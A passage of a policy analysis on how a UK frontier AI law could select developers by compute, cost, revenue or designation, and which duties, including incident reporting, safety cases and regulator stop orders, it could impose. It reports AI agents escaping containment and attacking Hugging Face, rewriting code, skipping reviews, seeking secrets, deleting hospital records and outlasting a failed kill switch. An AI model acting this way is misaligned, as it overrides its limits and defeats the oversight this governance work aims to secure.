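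Or suppose a security check had blocked the deletion. QinetiQ says that an incident may be reportable before it causes disruption, such as when an attacker has placed ransomware in a system for later use. But a blocked deletion leaves nothing behind. Miller says that the bill makes reporting such near misses voluntary at most. Only by monitoring its agents did his own company, HelmGuard, discover that they had changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, and that one had tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. A hospital that did not monitor its agent might never learn that it had nearly lost its records, and would then have nothing to report even if the law required it.

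## Which developers a narrow law would cover

Labour promised to regulate a "handful" of companies. Most people in the industry could name them, but an Act has to let any company work out whether the law covers it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill offers little help with this, because it identifies companies by the services they supply rather than the models they build.

### Five possible tests

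Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters used at each step by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by six. A developer knows the rough figure before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips, so a law can apply from the first day of training. But compute doesn't measure how well the resulting model performs. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which had taken less than a tenth as many, and reported that it beat Llama on most tests. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have covered the Llama model but not V3.

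Training cost is the price of that computing, usually at market rental rates. Ministers and voters can understand a sum of money more easily than 10²⁵, and few organisations can spend $100 million on one model. But chip prices change. If they halved, a training run that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million and fall below a $100 million threshold, although the model would be just as capable.

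A revenue test uses a company's annual sales, often including those of its affiliates so that a large company cannot avoid the law by working through a small subsidiary. Accountants already audit the figure, and a high threshold exempts start-ups and universities. But investors can fund frontier research long before a company has sales. Safe Superintelligence, an American company, raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product. A revenue test would not cover such a company, however powerful its models.

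Tested capability means what a model can do in a defined set of tests, such as breaking into a computer network without help. It comes closest of the five criteria to the danger that worries Parliament. But testers can only measure it once the model exists, which is too late for duties that should apply during training. They can also miss abilities if they prompt the model in the wrong way or it behaves differently under test. And someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it, which is a problem if testers can only get access through that law.

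The last option is designation, in which a minister or regulator names a company or model after applying criteria in the Act. Designation is the best option for dealing with surprises, since an official can name a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous despite a small budget. It fails when officials have not heard of the developer, or when they take too long. The Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into whether to designate Google's search business in January 2025 and designated it that October. Google was still going to dominate search nine months later, but a frontier developer can release several models in that time.

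### The tests in American and European law

Legislators elsewhere have mostly combined these tests.

| Law | Which models | Which companies | Who can change the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the Act presumes to carry "systemic risk" | Any that puts such a model on the EU market, whatever its revenue | The European Commission, which can also designate models below the line |
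| **California, SB 53** | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Any that trains one, with most duties only for those whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year | The legislature, after yearly advice from the state's technology department |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The legislature |
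| **US AI Kill Switch Act, a bill** | Systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices | Those that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | The Department of Homeland Security, every year |

California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's follows in January 2027, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. He adds that Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits from 2028. New York's legislators first passed a version that used training cost instead of revenue to decide which developers it covered. That version also covered models made by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a more powerful one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The legislators later adopted California's revenue test.

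Crossing the European threshold creates only a presumption that a model has the most advanced capabilities. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model does not have them. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can consider the model's test results and how many people use it.

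These thresholds can be compared by assuming a chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second (1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour) and rents for $2.50 an hour, which is realistic for Nvidia's widely used H100. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations cost about $17 million and 10²⁶ about $174 million, while $100 million pays for about 5.8 × 10²⁵. The federal bill's $100 million threshold therefore falls between the European and Californian ones. If the rental price halved, $100 million would pay for about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the federal threshold would rise above California's even if neither were amended.

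The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires the $500 million in revenue to come "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. On a literal reading, a model that went on sale in February 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer would have no duties for it until January 2028. By then the developer might have replaced it. A court might treat successive versions as one technology, and the Department of Homeland Security could rewrite the definition within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Even so, British drafters would do better to count the whole company's revenue, as California does.

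The bill applies to companies that train a covered model and to those that operate a system built around one. TechTarget (2026) therefore calls it broader than some state laws, but expects the revenue threshold to limit it to major developers and systems builders. In late November it was still in committee. Its sponsor, the Democrat Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

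### Four models, four sets of answers

The differences between the tests matter most for borderline developers. The table applies the tests to a large American laboratory's flagship model, a Chinese open-weight model (DeepSeek's V3), a London start-up that adapts someone else's model, and a frontier model that only its developer uses.

| | EU AI Act | California and New York | AI Kill Switch Act |
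|---|---|---|---|
| **American flagship** | Yes, almost certainly | Yes, very probably | Yes, once it has earned $500 million in a calendar year |
| **DeepSeek V3** | No, unless the Commission designates it | No | No |
| **London start-up** | Not as the developer of a systemic-risk model | No | No, because it earns too little |
| **Internal frontier model** | Generally not until it reaches the market | Yes, if the company's revenue is high enough for the full duties | No |

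OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the compute used to train their flagship models, but the scale of their computing makes it fairly clear that a narrow law would cover them. A developer running 100,000 of the chips described above would pass 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in 29 days, and would reach $100 million of computing in 17 days. Every test except a very high revenue threshold would cover such a company, so the choice of test hardly affects the largest developers.

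The figures are best for the Chinese model, V3, because DeepSeek published them. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at each step and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers by each other and by six gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. DeepSeek put the cost of renting the chips at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, far below the $100 million in the federal bill. V3 dates from December 2024, and newer models are larger. A model with twice the active parameters, trained on twice as much text, would need four times the compute, or 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but still well below the American ones.

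According to his office, Rep. Ted Lieu has said that his bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem". The bill's wording is less clear. A cloud company that ran an expensive open-weight model for its customers could meet every test in the bill, even though somebody else had trained the model.

A narrow law would clearly not cover the London start-up, which should reassure ministers who worry about small firms. Suppose the start-up fine-tunes Llama 3.1 with 10²² operations, about $17,000 worth of computing. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its new developer only if it uses more than about a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1 that would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, over a thousand times what the start-up used. California's law applies only to developers that do enough training themselves,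 and a start-up that only sends requests to a model over the internet does none.

However, a company can remove the safety training from an open-weight model with a similarly small amount of computing, and no compute or revenue test would detect this. Parliament could address it with a rule on misuse or on publishing dangerous models. If it instead lowered the threshold enough to cover everyone who fine-tunes a model, the law would no longer be narrow.

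The laws differ most on models that developers use only internally. The European and federal tests depend on a model being offered to somebody, whereas California's applies once a company starts training. AISI's directors warned Burnham about internal use, and the Hugging Face breach began with it. Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that breach, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the agents were using an unreleased model and that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being "structured" once the agents had escaped, but OpenAI still would not have been offering the model to anyone.

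An outline that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on 30 November would require developers to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Such a rule needs a way to determine which developers it covers before the model exists. It could use planned compute, planned spending, company revenue or designation of the company, but not the model's tested capability.

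### Why compute is becoming a worse guide

For most of the past decade, the model trained with the most compute was usually among the most capable, so training compute was a rough proxy for danger. The link has weakened for several reasons.

Secrecy is one obstacle to setting a compute threshold. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. Other leading closed developers also withhold their compute figures, so outsiders have to estimate them from chips, electricity and training time. A law could require companies to give a regulator the true figures, but Parliament would have to choose the threshold first, without being sure which models it would cover.

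Rising efficiency is a more lasting difficulty. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, so a developer well below California's threshold could reach it. The estimate covers models up to 2023, and the present rate could be faster or slower.

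Developers also make models much more capable after the main training run. DeepSeek made R1, which reasons through problems step by step, by giving V3's base model further training that rewarded correct answers. The company put the cost of that extra training at $294,000, about 5 per cent of what it had spent on the original run. R1 solved 80 per cent of the problems from an American mathematics competition, up from 39 per cent for V3. California counts compute from later training, but R1's extra training barely changed the total. No training threshold counts the extra compute a customer pays for when a finished model spends longer on a question, or the software tools that turn a model into an agent.

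Meanwhile, cheaper chips have the opposite effect, letting more companies cross the threshold. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, attacked a draft American bill in October 2026 because it would treat any model above 10²⁵ operations as frontier. He wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), which says Anthropic drafted it. His forecast is exaggerated, since most technology companies build on other companies' models. But a well-funded start-up can already afford a training run that costs about $17 million, and the price will fall.

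A fixed threshold can therefore come to cover more companies that are nowhere near the frontier, while missing efficient models that can do what a frontier model did two years earlier. Adding a revenue test would exclude some of those companies, but the law would then miss more of the efficient models.

How serious this is depends on what Parliament wants the law to do. The largest developers also benefit from efficiency gains, but they still spend enormous amounts on computing. A high threshold that officials update each year should therefore continue to cover the few companies developing the most advanced models, which the manifesto promise was about. It is much less suitable for identifying every model that could help someone attack a hospital, because models need less and less computing to reach that level of ability.

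### A threshold first, then designation

Supporters of compute thresholds usually reply that a threshold need only determine who must notify a regulator, who then looks at the model and decides which duties apply. A start-up that crossed the threshold by mistake would only have to fill in a form and perhaps attend a meeting. This largely answers Sacks, provided that the heavy duties do not start automatically.

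The EU Act comes close to this arrangement, and Britain has used a version of it in competition law. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can designate a company only if its turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. This threshold rules out nearly every business in the country. The authority then investigates the few that remain, and a company can challenge its decision before a tribunal.

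Unlike the competition test, a frontier law would need a way to designate developers below the turnover threshold, such as DeepSeek. Officials would also need to act in less than nine months. Parliament could impose duties on the most obvious developers immediately by setting a threshold they clearly exceed, and use designation for the rest. An interim designation lasting a few weeks might cover a model that alarmed AISI's testers while the regulator gathered evidence.

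Officials would also need some information about a developer before designating it. A company above the threshold would notify the regulator, but one below it would have no reason to, and a foreign company with no British business might not respond to requests for information. AISI could download and test open-weight models without permission. For closed models from unknown developers, officials would depend on foreign governments, published results, whistleblowers and chance discoveries.

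Some people will object to giving ministers so much discretion, as peers already did with the cyber bill. Parliament can limit that discretion by listing the criteria in the Act, requiring published reasons and allowing an appeal. The US House of Representatives bill lists what the Department of Homeland Security must consider when it redraws the definitions: the burden on small businesses, what the technology can do in cybersecurity or with weapons, and how companies release their models. A court could check a minister's decision against a list like that, though the list would not stop a minister from making a bad decision.

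There is also a case for copying California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, because companies that already check whether they meet them could reuse the result in the UK. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices as it implements its law will affect AI governance around the world. If the UK copied the thresholds, though, it would need its own power to change them, or the coverage of its law would depend on California's legislature.

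### What British proposals have said

No British government has published a number that defines which developers a narrow law would cover. The manifesto referred to a "handful" of companies, while the King's Speech referred only to "those working to develop" the most powerful models. The tenth-largest developer could not tell from either phrase whether it would be covered. Both phrases concern development, so they could include a model that is never released outside its laboratory.

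In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked ministers for more exact criteria, including model performance and training compute, as Computer Weekly reported. The committee wanted them to trigger a decision to legislate, but the same measurements would also have worked for deciding which developers a law should cover. Peter Kyle's postponed bill instead covered a type of technology, large language models. Without a further threshold, it would include small models that run on a laptop and exclude a powerful system that designs proteins.

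Narayan has said little about which developers a narrow law should cover. In April 2026, an MP asked him about independent assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. He answered that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament. His answer leaves open earlier regulation for the remaining systems, but he did not describe them.

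Alex Sobel's private member's bill relies entirely on capability. It defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A developer could hardly test for this safely, and by the time a system met the definition, a regulator might be unable to act. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources and inputs that someone could use to build such a system. Most of its coverage would depend on how officials defined precursors, and large amounts of computing power would be an obvious candidate.

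Even the broad law that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants would need a way to define which systems count as frontier. According to Mondaq, the committee's proposed prohibitions include developing very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence, and the details would be settled after a public consultation.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee comes closest to a workable answer. According to SCL, the computer-law society, it wants duties on developers of "designated high-risk systems" and a fresh assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially. Reassessment would cover cases like R1, where a cheap round of further training transformed what the model could do. Designation would let officials apply the duties to a model that had cost little to train.

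But "high-risk" is an ambiguous term to use in a narrow law. In the EU AI Act it covers software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, and thousands of ordinary companies make or use such tools. If Parliament adopted the committee's wording without specifying frontier models, a minister could later extend the law to those companies by designation, without a new Act. The drafters could prevent this by allowing designation only for general-purpose models, and only where the danger comes from the model's capabilities rather than from how a customer uses it.

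## What a law could require during development

The most detailed British proposal so far for what a law should require of AI developers is *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The MPs identified ten gaps in the UK's safeguards and asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill to close them. Nine of the gaps suggest a duty on developers or a power over them. The other is for ministers to close, because they have not defined the harms and levels of risk they would refuse to accept.

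### The hearing of 13 October

On 13 October the committee questioned four AI researchers, then a senior representative from each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and finally three officials (*AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026).

One of the researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, reports that Kokotajlo called the whole industry's tolerance of risk "catastrophically high". He also said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements, and that some internal research and forecasts were never released. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, recalled resistance to calling the technology "dangerous". Adler left in late 2024 and accepted that the culture may have changed since, so the two men's accounts are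 better evidence of why staff keep quiet than of how OpenAI behaves today.

The companies disagreed about whether they needed a law, according to *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), a report by the Argentine news outlet Infobae. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said the rules should be compulsory. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon wanted some compulsory elements, starting with incident reports. When asked directly whether he supported a binding framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind replied that the company's priority was standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed that Britain already had sector regulators to build on. Ministers may give more weight to Google DeepMind's reluctance than to Anthropic's support, because a British law would affect Google DeepMind most.

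Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told Wired that he had held the session to expose these differences and to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. He therefore went in with a conclusion in mind, but the officials' answers supported it regardless of how he had framed the questions. Cat Little, the most senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole regime was voluntary for the moment. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, said that his institute did not certify, approve or reject models. Byrne said afterwards, in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), that officials had admitted the government had not decided "how or when it will act".

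### Ten duties, from lightest to heaviest

The table lists the possible duties roughly in order of how much they would demand of a developer. The middle column follows SCL's account of the committee's recommendations. The American state laws start from a published safety plan, which is not among the committee's ten gaps.

| Duty | What the committee recommends | Closest duty abroad |
|---|---|---|
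| **Publish a safety plan** | No separate recommendation | California requires one, and New York will from January 2027 |
| **Report incidents** | Compulsory reports, including near misses | California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. The EU's code of practice allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Protect whistleblowers** | Protected channels for raising concerns | California bans retaliation and requires an anonymous channel |
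| **Give evaluators access** | Meaningful access for independent evaluators | The European Commission can demand access to test a model |
| **Let others check safety claims** | A regulator can require independent verification | Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 |
| **Control training and internal use** | Safeguards that apply while a system is being developed | California requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
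| **Prove safety before release** | A compulsory assessment that outsiders scrutinise, repeated after any major change | The EU requires tests and risk reduction, but no approval |
| **Take extra care with open-weight models** | Stronger safeguards where nobody can reverse a release | The EU applies its systemic-risk duties to open and closed models alike |
| **Pay for harm** | Clear responsibility along the supply chain, and routes to redress | EU countries must treat software as a product in liability law from 9 December 2026 |
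| **Stop when ordered** | A regulator can pause risky training and testing, block a release or suspend a service | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

The committee regards targeted rules like these as one of five approaches, and thinks ministers may need all five. The others are a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for people who misuse models, and an international convention.

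During development, the general duty would add the most, because targeted rules cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already places such a duty on employers, who must protect the public as well as their staff, so far as is reasonably practicable. Courts decide what that means in each case. A similar duty could have applied to OpenAI's escaped agents before anyone thought to write a containment rule. But a developer might find out only in court which precautions it should have taken.

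The remaining approaches mostly matter later. Digital rights help people after a system has harmed them. A criminal offence may deter a fraudster, but it will not deter an AI agent acting against its instructions. A convention needs other governments to sign it.

### Plans, incident reports and whistleblowers

A safety plan sets out which dangers a developer tests for, what results would make it hold a model back, and how it protects the model from theft. California's largest developers must publish such a plan, follow it and review it every year. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The duty is light because most of these companies had published plans anyway, and each still chooses its own limits, so a company can comply by following a lax plan. The duty is useful mainly because outsiders can compare the plans and the state can act when a company breaks its own.

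Incident reporting would require more of companies, since they would have to reveal what went wrong. It was also the duty Duff Gordon put first, so it may be the easiest for ministers to introduce. The hard part is deciding what counts as an incident. In the committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), published before the hearing, MPs suggested deceptive behaviour, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised copying and signs that human control may be failing. Any of these could occur without hurting anyone.

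California's definition is much narrower. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception of the developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that the law did not require a report.

A definition as broad as the MPs' could produce a great many reports. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. If the two companies sent a regulator 30,000 reports a year and each took an hour to read, reading them would occupy 18 officials full-time. A sensible law would require quick reports of serious incidents and periodic summaries of the rest, with details on request.

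Companies will also report less if they expect a fine for what they disclose. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has proposed that when companies have to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not use that information to penalise them (Piper Alderman, *Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. Similarly, Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch looks for causes and does not assign blame, which encourages pilots and airlines to be frank with it.

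Whistleblowers matter because a reporting duty relies on the company to notice an incident and admit to it. British employment law already protects workers who reveal a danger to health or safety or a breach of a legal obligation, and a contract cannot remove that protection. But an employee who thinks a training run is reckless may be unable to point to any law it breaks, since few laws cover training. If developers had new legal duties, staff could report a specific breach to a regulator.

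Fear of losing money also keeps people quiet. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped such terms. A British law could make them unenforceable for staff in London, but would do little for a researcher employed in San Francisco. It should also protect more employees than California's law, which covers only those whose job is to assess or manage serious risks. Under a similar limit, an engineer who stumbled on a problem might have no protection.

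### Access and independent checks

A law could give evaluators a right to different levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators send a finished model questions, as customers do, and study the answers. With more access, they can switch off the safety filters, test earlier versions and see the company's own results. Infobae reported that, in letters sent before the hearing, the committee also asked about AISI's access to training data. With the deepest access, evaluators work inside the company, read its records and talk to its engineers.

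Only this last kind would show an outsider how a company uses a model it has not released. Australia's committee recommends embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", and suggests that companies training abroad could meet the requirement through the network of national AI safety institutes. That arrangement would suit Britain, where very little frontier training takes place. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called for outside evaluators with permanent access.

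Evaluators with that much access could leak valuable secrets, so they would need security vetting. They could also lose their independence. Someone who spends a year in a company's office, and whose employer wants the contract renewed, may hesitate to write a damaging report. Parliament would therefore have to decide who appoints and pays the evaluators, and whether the company may cut anything before publication, which was the subject of Byrne's complaint about Anthropic's redactions. A regulator could receive the full report and decide what to remove from the public version.

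Independent verification uses this access to test a particular claim. Suppose a developer says its model cannot give a novice serious help in making a nerve agent. Evaluators might repeat the company's tests, try to get round the model's safeguards, and ask chemists to judge its answers. If they find no problem, the claim becomes more credible but is not proved, because someone else may later find a way past the safeguards. The committee's plan to reassess systems after major changes partly addresses this problem.

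Expensive checks can also protect large companies from competition. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that OpenAI has called for mandatory independent assessments, which a company with billions of dollars can easily afford. In the United States, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, raised the same suspicion about Amodei's request for an exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety. Ferguson warned that people might see this as "moat digging". OpenAI's answer is to confine the rules to the biggest developers. That would spare small firms, but a growing company would face the whole cost as soon as it crossed the threshold. Parliament could soften this by phasing the duties in.

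### Training and internal use

The duties described so far mostly produce information, while controls on development would change how a company works. Before a large training run, a developer might have to assess the risks and tell the regulator how it would contain the model. During the run, it would test partly trained versions at agreed points to detect dangerous abilities before training ended. Once staff began using the model, the company would limit what the model could access, record its actions and require a person to approve important steps, such as changing the code that monitors it.

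Amodei accepts the idea of rules during development. The principles for legislation in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. All of these except the measures on pace match the committee's list. The committee would let a regulator pause a risky project, but none of the ten gaps it identifies concerns the speed of the field as a whole. Burnham's four principles, as LBC summarises them, are less demanding than either and contain nothing specific on training or internal use.

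California already lightly regulates developers' internal use of their own models. The largest developers must, normally every three months, send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from this use. AISI's directors would presumably welcome such a summary, given their letter to Burnham about companies using AI to build AI. But it describes the company's own assessment and does not oblige the company to change anything.

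Containment rules would have to allow for some failures. Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed containment failures in September 2026. If every escape were an offence, all four would have broken the law within a month and had a strong reason to keep quiet about later escapes. Parliament could instead require several independent barriers, constant monitoring and a tested way to shut an agent down, and punish companies for lacking these rather than for each escape. The regulator would still need experts who could recognise a token barrier.

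### Proving that a model is safe to release

Today AISI looks for dangers in a model, and the developer decides what to do about any it finds. Under a duty to provide safety evidence, the developer would instead have to make the case for releasing the model.

Britain has required safety cases in other dangerous industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an operator has identified the main hazards and controlled them. Offshore oil operators have had to give one to the regulator since reforms that followed the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. An AI developer could make a similar case for each serious danger. It might argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, or that it has the ability but safeguards prevent the harm.

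Developers can probably make the first argument less often as their models improve. In LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, Booth-Smith said that Anthropic believed its deployed models were safe and had mitigations in place, but that models could possibly cause real harm by helping people create biological or chemical weapons. The case for release would then rest on safeguards, and AISI's directors see no reliable evidence that safeguards will keep up. If they are right, a developer could become unable to make its case, and the duty would then act as a ban on release until the science improved. Supporters would see that as its purpose, but ministers should understand this effect before calling pre-release evidence a modest requirement.

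OpenAI has shown that a company can decide by itself not to release a model. Duff Gordon told the committee that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, had not progressed enough. He offered this as proof that OpenAI was not "racing to the bottom", and it is fair evidence of that. But the decision depended on OpenAI's own judgement, and nobody outside the company could have required a less careful or less well-funded developer to do the same.

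Open-weight models need a stricter version of the test, because a developer cannot recall them if somebody finds a fault. Evaluators should therefore assume that somebody will remove the safety training, so they should remove it themselves and test the resulting model. The law could also require the developer to let people use the model through its website for a trial period before publishing the parameters.

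MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, gave the strongest reason for such caution on the day of the hearing. He said the misuse of AI that worried him most was its potential use for biological weapons, though he added that this had not yet happened. The case against such caution is that open-weight models are cheap and researchers can study them without a company's permission. A British rule would also bind Google and Meta, while a Chinese developer with no business in Britain could still publish any model. Ministers could reduce these drawbacks by applying the stricter test only to models more dangerous than those already available for download.

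### Who pays for the harm

Liability lets an injured person claim money from whoever was responsible. The prospect of a large bill gives the developer and its insurer a reason to look for dangers, so liability, unlike the other duties, can work even if the regulator doesn't understand the technology.

At present, someone harmed by a model in Britain would usually have to prove that the developer was careless. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 removes that burden for defective products, but it is doubtful whether software supplied over the internet counts as a product. Parliament could specify that it does. It could also require developers to disclose technical records in court, which would help victims such as the NHS trust whose AI agent deleted its files.

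Financial liability is less useful against the worst dangers because a company could not pay for the damage caused by a pandemic. An executive who expects a catastrophe of any size to bankrupt the company has no financial reason to care how large it is. In its letters to the companies, the committee therefore raised the personal responsibility of the executives who approve a release. An executive who could be fined or imprisoned for ignoring a known danger would have a reason to act on it even if the company expected to go bankrupt, although prosecutors would have to show what the executive had known.

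### The power to stop

Duff Gordon told the committee that OpenAI would treat a warning from MI5, MI6, GCHQ or AISI as a top priority, and could pause training or deployment, or abandon a release, if it controlled the model. Lord Booth-Smith said that Anthropic would withdraw a model if one of these agencies gave it convincing evidence of danger, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish news report. Under these promises, each company decides whether the evidence is convincing. Both men said their companies could not always switch off a model that another company was hosting.

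The committee wants a regulator to take that decision. The regulator's power would cover training and testing as well as release, which goes further than the foreign laws. California has no power to stop a model. New York's legislators first voted to forbid the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later dropped the ban. The European Commission can withdraw a model from the market, but that power does not suit a model that only the developer's staff are using.

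The power might work like the prohibition notice in the 1974 workplace safety Act. An inspector who believes an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can issue a notice that stops it immediately. The employer has 21 days to appeal to a tribunal, and the notice stays in force in the meantime unless the tribunal suspends it. The prohibition notice is the strongest power held by the successors of the 1833 factory inspectors, whom Narayan praised for making the law effective.

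One possible version for frontier AI would treat three kinds of evidence differently.

| Evidence | First order | Speed | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An agent is active outside its test environment** | Stop the test and preserve the records | Hours, on the decision of a duty official | The company complies first and can ask for a review the next day |
| **A model gives serious help with a biological weapon, and its safeguards fail** | Delay release, and pause training if it is making the danger worse | Days, once AISI has repeated the test | A tribunal hears the case within two weeks, partly in private |
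| **The developer withholds records or access** | No release in Britain until it complies | Weeks, after a written warning | An ordinary appeal before the order takes effect |

The last kind of evidence is the easiest to prove, because the regulator need only show that it asked and the company refused. The middle kind is the hardest, because the two sides could disagree about how much help counts as serious and whether the tests were realistic.

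Ministers should probably stay out of individual decisions. If the Prime Minister could lift an order against a company, the company would lobby him and its home government might threaten tariffs. Parliament could let ministers set the limits and the regulator apply them, while AISI supplies the technical evidence.

A legal order would be too slow to replace a company's own controls. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and the model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. An official would hardly have had time to read the first report by then. A legal power is more useful afterwards, to stop the company from restarting the model before finding the cause.

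Pausing training does less harm to outsiders than suspending a service. Developers save copies of a model as they train it and can resume from the latest one, whereas a hospital that loses a service may have to cancel appointments. For the company, a two-week pause in a run on 100,000 chips that rent for $2.50 an hour each would cost $84 million, or $6 million a day, minus whatever it earned by using the chips for something else. It might lose more by falling behind a competitor. These losses are small compared with the harms that would justify an emergency order, but they are large enough to justify a quick appeal, and perhaps a rule that the order lapses after two weeks unless the regulator proves its case.

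Over training in Texas, the regulator would have only the indirect pressure of fines and lost British sales.

### How much risk is too much?

A regulator cannot fairly stop a company for exceeding a limit that nobody has set. Rough describes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Opponents of a law can reasonably argue that Parliament should wait for experts to agree on a measure of unacceptable risk, because any official who acts without one will be guessing.

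The committee replies that experts cannot settle this alone. It argues that ministers must decide how much danger the public should accept in return for the benefits of AI, because this is a political question and ministers answer to Parliament. It adds that companies and the public are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. The committee has a good case, because each developer is already deciding for itself how much danger is acceptable.

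Governments have also put numbers on such risks before. Under California's law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive includes probability as well. It treats the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if engineers expect such an accident more often than once every 5,000 years.

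Ministers could adopt that figure for AI now, but no developer could show that it complied. An engineer can estimate the chance of an explosion at a chemical plant from years of records on how often valves and pumps fail. Nobody has such records for a model that is a month old and behaves differently from the last one. The committee's reply settles who should choose the limit, but not how anyone would measure a model against it.

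For now, ministers could set limits on things that evaluators can observe. Some would cover a model's capabilities, such as helping people with no training complete the difficult steps in making a pathogen. Others would cover an agent's conduct, such as entering an outside system without permission. Limits on conduct are easier to apply, because the event either happened or did not, but they work only after a warning sign has appeared. Officials would choose some limits badly and need to revise them, which is a reason to put the limits in regulations that ministers can change. Putting the duty to set them in the Act would prevent ministers from delaying.

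### A regulator separate from AISI

AISI looks like the natural regulator, and LabourList published an argument for choosing it because of its technical expertise. The committee instead wants a new statutory body to make and enforce the decisions, with AISI continuing to supply evidence.

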